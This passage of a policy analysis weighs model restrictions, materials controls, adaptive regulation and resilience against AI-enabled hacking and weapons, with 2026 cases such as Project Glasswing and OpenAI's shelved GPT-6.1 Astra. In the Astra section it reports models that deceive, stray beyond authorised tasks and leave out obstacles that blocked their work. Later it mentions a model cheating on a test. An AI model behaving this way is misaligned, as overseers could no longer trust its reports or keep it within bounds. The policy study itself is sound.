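| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
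| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models for particular classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the sale of particular materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who further train a closed model on, for example, biological or chemical data.

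Suppose making a weapon requires a doctorate and materials from a lightly regulated supplier, and the government does nothing. A new model then enables people with a master's degree to make the weapon, so the government considers restricting models or materials. It regulates materials heavily, after which it again needs to take no further action. If the next model enables hobbyists to make the weapon, the government can only restrict models, because it has already restricted materials. Controls on materials are therefore enough only while the weapon still takes considerable expertise to make.

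Restricting models may also come too late. If the model that enabled the hobbyists is open-weight, the government can restrict later models but cannot recall the copies that people already have. It would have to restrict open-weight models before release, when its only evidence is tests and forecasts.

The expertise indicator can change quickly. Sperisen and colleagues found that the agents of April 2026 made hacking possible for far more people than the chatbots of August 2025 had. In a version of the table for hacking, the indicator would have moved to the "average person" column in about eight months. The materials indicator would not help monitor hacking, since a hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. Each kind of attack needs its own indicators, and NTIA also expects evaluators to keep separate profiles for different risks.

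### What the table leaves out

NTIA offers the table to illustrate how officials might decide, and does not recommend particular thresholds or measures. A government that wanted to use such a table would have to add probability, severity, cost and timing.

The table ignores how many people want to make a weapon, so it treats one that violent groups have sought for decades the same as one that nobody has tried to build. A poison that might kill five people falls in the same cell as a virus that might kill millions, if both are equally easy to make. Where a cell lists several measures, the table does not help officials choose between them, although restricting a popular class of AI model could cost far more than restricting one chemical. The table also does not show how long each measure takes to work.

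An invented example shows how much these omissions matter. In the cell for a master's degree and an unrestricted supplier, the options are to restrict models or materials. Restricting models costs $3bn a year, prevents 60% of the expected loss and takes effect within a month. Restricting materials costs $0.2bn a year and prevents 40%, but takes a year to set up. The chance of an attack is 2% a year.

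If an attack would cost $50bn, the expected loss is $1bn a year. Restricting materials prevents $0.4bn of it and is worthwhile, but restricting models costs $3bn and prevents only $0.6bn. If an attack would cost $500bn, the expected loss is $10bn a year, and restricting models prevents $6bn of it for the same $3bn. In that case, the government should restrict models at once and start work on restricting materials. When the controls on materials take effect, the expected loss without the model restriction falls to $6bn. The model restriction then prevents only $3.6bn at a cost of $3bn, so it is barely worth keeping.

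### Guiding questions

The table lists only three kinds of measure, but governments have many more. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) provides guiding questions for officials who face AI systems that can plan and carry out cyberattacks. The questions cover diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military, intelligence and work with private companies.

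The right response depends on who is attacking. Police might arrest a criminal gang or freeze its accounts, but a government would probably deal with a foreign state through diplomacy or its armed forces. Officials cannot tell a gang from a state using a table that records only expertise and materials.

Officials can discuss every question and still have no measure ready, because nobody has to commit to an answer. They could avoid this by working through the questions during an exercise and recording what they would do, who would do it and under which law. Hodgson and colleagues recommend that governments continue to run war games, which would be a good occasion for this.

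### Adaptive planning

In adaptive planning, officials identify signs that each policy will soon stop working and prepare its replacement in advance. NTIA's table lists measures for the present situation, but an adaptive plan also shows when to start preparing for the next one.

Suppose a health ministry requires hospitals to install urgent software fixes within 14 days. The rule works as long as attackers need at least 14 days to write an exploit. Once they need less, the ministry will have to replace the rule with a system that installs fixes automatically and disconnects equipment that cannot be updated. That system takes six months to build, so if the time attackers need is halving every six months, the ministry has to start building when that time falls to 28 days. A rise in attacks that use flaws before a fix exists would be a sign that the new system is also becoming inadequate. The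 next step would be to divide hospital networks into sections so that a break-in cannot spread.

Such a plan can fail if AI advances suddenly. If one new model cuts the time to write an exploit from 40 days to two, the ministry gets no warning at 28 days. It therefore also needs a crude measure that it can use immediately, such as disconnecting the most exposed systems while engineers build the better defence.

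*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. It proposes periodic reviews, and scenarios for extreme outcomes that officials might not otherwise imagine. It also warns that people react to rules, for instance by getting round them, so regulators should prepare to cope with a danger as well as to prevent it.

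### What each response reduces and how long it takes

A body choosing among responses needs to know which part of the risk each one reduces and when it will start to work.

| Response | Mainly reduces | Time before it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to a new closed model | Threat | None, if the restriction starts at release | Open-weight models catch up, recently within four to seven months |
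| Restrict the sale of materials | Threat | Depends on whether the government already has the legal power | Buyers may find other sellers or substitutes |
| Fix software flaws | Vulnerability | Hours to months, depending on the organisation | Some equipment cannot be updated |
| Replace weak cryptography | Vulnerability | Years | Messages that attackers have already stored stay exposed |
| Impose new duties on hospitals and utilities | Vulnerability and consequence | Usually years, if it needs a new law | Operators may comply only on paper |
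| Practise recovery and working without computers | Consequence | Exercises can start soon, but repairing the weaknesses they reveal takes longer | Recovery cannot bring back the dead |

The fastest measure also lasts the shortest time. The Federation of American Scientists argues for several layers of defence because each layer has gaps, and serious failures happen when those gaps line up.

Preparation can shorten some of the delays. The federation suggests that the US government agree contracts in advance and create a reserve of AI experts who already have security clearance, because ordinary federal hiring is too slow for a crisis.

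### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best-documented response of 2026 began at Anthropic. The company expected Claude Mythos Preview to be so capable that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

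No rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic states that its decision "does not stem from" the requirements of its safety framework, which it had revised in February to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. Its summary of catastrophic risks under the framework covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic judged the risks covered to be low, so the framework did not call for a restriction.

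On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that only selected organisations would get the model, to find and fix flaws in important software. They included 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 others. The company also gave $4m to groups that maintain open-source software. One flaw the model found had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it.

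Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations. The number of flaws fixed and the share of systems with the fixes installed would be better measures of what the restriction had achieved than the number of flaws found.

Willison, an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Governments moved more slowly than the company. Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials when it announced the project, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in April. But the European Commission's agreement on access came on 1 June and President Trump's order on voluntary reviews on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement.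 That is fast for a government, but a week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of the model's own behaviour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), published on 28 September, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

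Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had a relevant standard beforehand, and it acted before any customer could use the model. But OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether the model had met it. A company under more commercial pressure could have lowered the standard or interpreted the results more leniently.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Even a successful delay can therefore leave some faults in place, so a body that relies on such decisions should check which results improved and which got worse.

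### Britain's measures of October 2026

On 12 October, the UK government announced a set of defences against AI risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) cites the growing power and autonomy of AI systems as the reason, but does not cite a particular indicator or threshold. The announcement came six months after Mythos Preview and just over two months after the AI Security Institute disclosed its testing incident.

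Only some of the measures had begun. The government was extending its use of AI to defend its computers, after two pilots helped it find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses. The AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, and work was under way on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to.

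The government also said it would explore changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, and look at how organisations could report near misses. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was an appeal, because the announcement included no new power to stop a release. The government could act quickly on its own computers, but new duties for others would have to wait for legislation.

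### Automatic triggers or judgement

People made these decisions case by case. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany argues that legislators should instead pass laws today that take effect automatically as AI changes. A trigger would impose a rule once models reached a set benchmark. A sliding scale would tighten a rule gradually as models became more capable. A decision tree would set out different laws for different outcomes, such as unemployment benefits if AI destroys jobs and better sick leave if it creates them.

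Skladany argues that problems are easier to stop early, that legislators would not need to guess which future will arrive, and that companies would know in advance which rules to expect. Skladany considers the voluntary promises in AI companies' safety frameworks insufficient because they do not bind every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide what is safe enough. Project Glasswing supports this criticism, because a less careful developer could have put an equally capable model on general sale.

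But Project Glasswing also shows that triggers respond only to dangers their drafters foresaw. Anthropic's own framework did not call for the restriction that the company thought necessary. A trigger in law would also be hard to keep up to date. The hardest tier of FrontierMath went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months, and a legislature may need longer than that to amend an act. Skladany rightly replies that legislators can always change an adaptive law, but they may still do so too slowly.

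A sliding scale reduces the incentive to keep a model's score just below a threshold. If strict rules begin at 50%, a developer has a strong incentive to make sure its model scores 49%. If the rules instead tighten a little with every few points, the developer gains very little by lowering the score slightly.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the law gives the government powers in advance and officials decide when to use them. The measures would start with demands for information, tests and safeguards, and could extend to restricting access to computing power. This would save the time officials now spend looking for legal authority. Microsoft would have to obey such rules, but as a large company it can bear the cost more easily than its smaller competitors.

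Crossing a threshold could automatically trigger minor steps, such as further tests or a short delay before release. Officials should decide whether to take larger steps, but they should do so by a deadline and publish their reasons, even if they decide to do nothing. Otherwise they can avoid a difficult decision by postponing it.

### Restricting models or building resilience

Supporters of restrictions want to stop a dangerous capability before it spreads. The Federation of American Scientists argues that early intervention can keep dangers out of settings where they are harder to control, and that resilience should not become an excuse for ignoring preventable risks. The argument is most convincing for biological weapons, because a country that recovers well from an epidemic has still lost the people who died. Skladany suggests that a law might one day ban connecting AI models that design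 biological agents to robots that make them.

One argument against restrictions is that they also affect researchers, small companies and defenders, most of whom mean no harm. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the US government in 2024 not to restrict open model weights at that time, but to monitor the risks, build the capacity to respond quickly and keep the option of restricting some models later. Two years of progress have weakened the case for that advice on hacking, because agents can now do what novices could not. Restrictions can also fail without warning if a single model is stolen or openly published, and the federation accepts that technical controls are brittle.

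Resilience helps whichever model an attacker uses, and often when the attacker uses no AI. A hospital that can restore its records within a day is also safer from ordinary criminals. But resilience is slow to build, and thousands of organisations have to pay for it, whereas a handful of companies can restrict the leading closed models. Many of those organisations will invest too little in resilience because part of the benefit goes to others. A water company that prevents an outage also protects the businesses that depend on it, which pay it nothing extra.

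For hacking, restrictions and stronger defences work best together. Microsoft recommends using the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target, which is what Project Glasswing set out to do. A restriction without such repairs only postpones the danger. For a weapon that could kill millions, restrictions deserve more weight, and a government may reasonably keep a restriction in place even when it cannot say how defenders will use the time.

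### Relaxing a measure

Governments and companies usually plan how to introduce a measure in more detail than how to end it. The capability of the best models seldom falls, so a government or company that waits for a fall may never lift a restriction. Better reasons to lift one are that safeguards have improved, defenders have fixed the weaknesses, the indicator was wrong, or attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

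Anthropic relaxed its restriction in stages. In April it said that general release would require safeguards able to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would first try them on a less risky model. In June it released a new model in two versions. Anthropic says Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and hacking, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and lacks the relevant safeguards. Anthropic says that in October it gave security professionals who pass its checks three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks.

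This approach lets the company tighten access again for one group without affecting everyone. But the April announcement did not specify how strong the safeguards had to be, so outsiders could not check whether Anthropic had met its condition. The strongest outside evidence, FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, came only in July, after the release. A government that imposes a restriction could set such a test in advance as the condition for lifting it.

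An indicator can also look safe only because the measure is working. In NTIA's table, heavy regulation of materials brings the case of a person with a master's degree back to "Nothing". If officials repealed the regulation for that reason, the materials would become easy to buy again and the danger would return. Before ending a measure, officials need to estimate what the indicator would show without it. They can lift the measure in one region or for one group first to see what happens, unless a single failure would be catastrophic.

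If a measure starts and ends at the same threshold, small changes in the results can switch it on and off repeatedly. Suppose a restriction starts when a model succeeds in 50% of attacks on a standard set of defended networks. Once defences had improved, officials could lift it only after three successive tests below 35%. If the true rate is still 50% and each test has a 20% chance of falling below 35% by luck, the chance of three such results in a row is only 0.8%. The drawback is that a restriction stays in place for at least three tests after it is no longer needed.

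If an indicator proves wrong, for example because a model cheated on the test, officials should check every other measure that relies on it. While reviewers investigate, it makes sense to keep a restriction that imposes little burden and suspend one that imposes a heavy burden.

Expiry dates force a decision, but they suit restrictions better than protections, because supporters of a restriction then have to show that it is still necessary. A protection, such as the US law on sharing information about cyber threats, can lapse while the danger continues. Measures can also end for political reasons, as the US duty to share safety test results did. Regular reviews make it easier to see whether a change follows the evidence. The World Internet Conference expects such reviews to return some risks to routine management as safeguards improve.

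A company that relaxes restrictions by giving more people access to a closed model can withdraw that access the next day, but it cannot recall the model's weights once it has published them. Publishing the weights should therefore come last and require stronger evidence than any earlier step.
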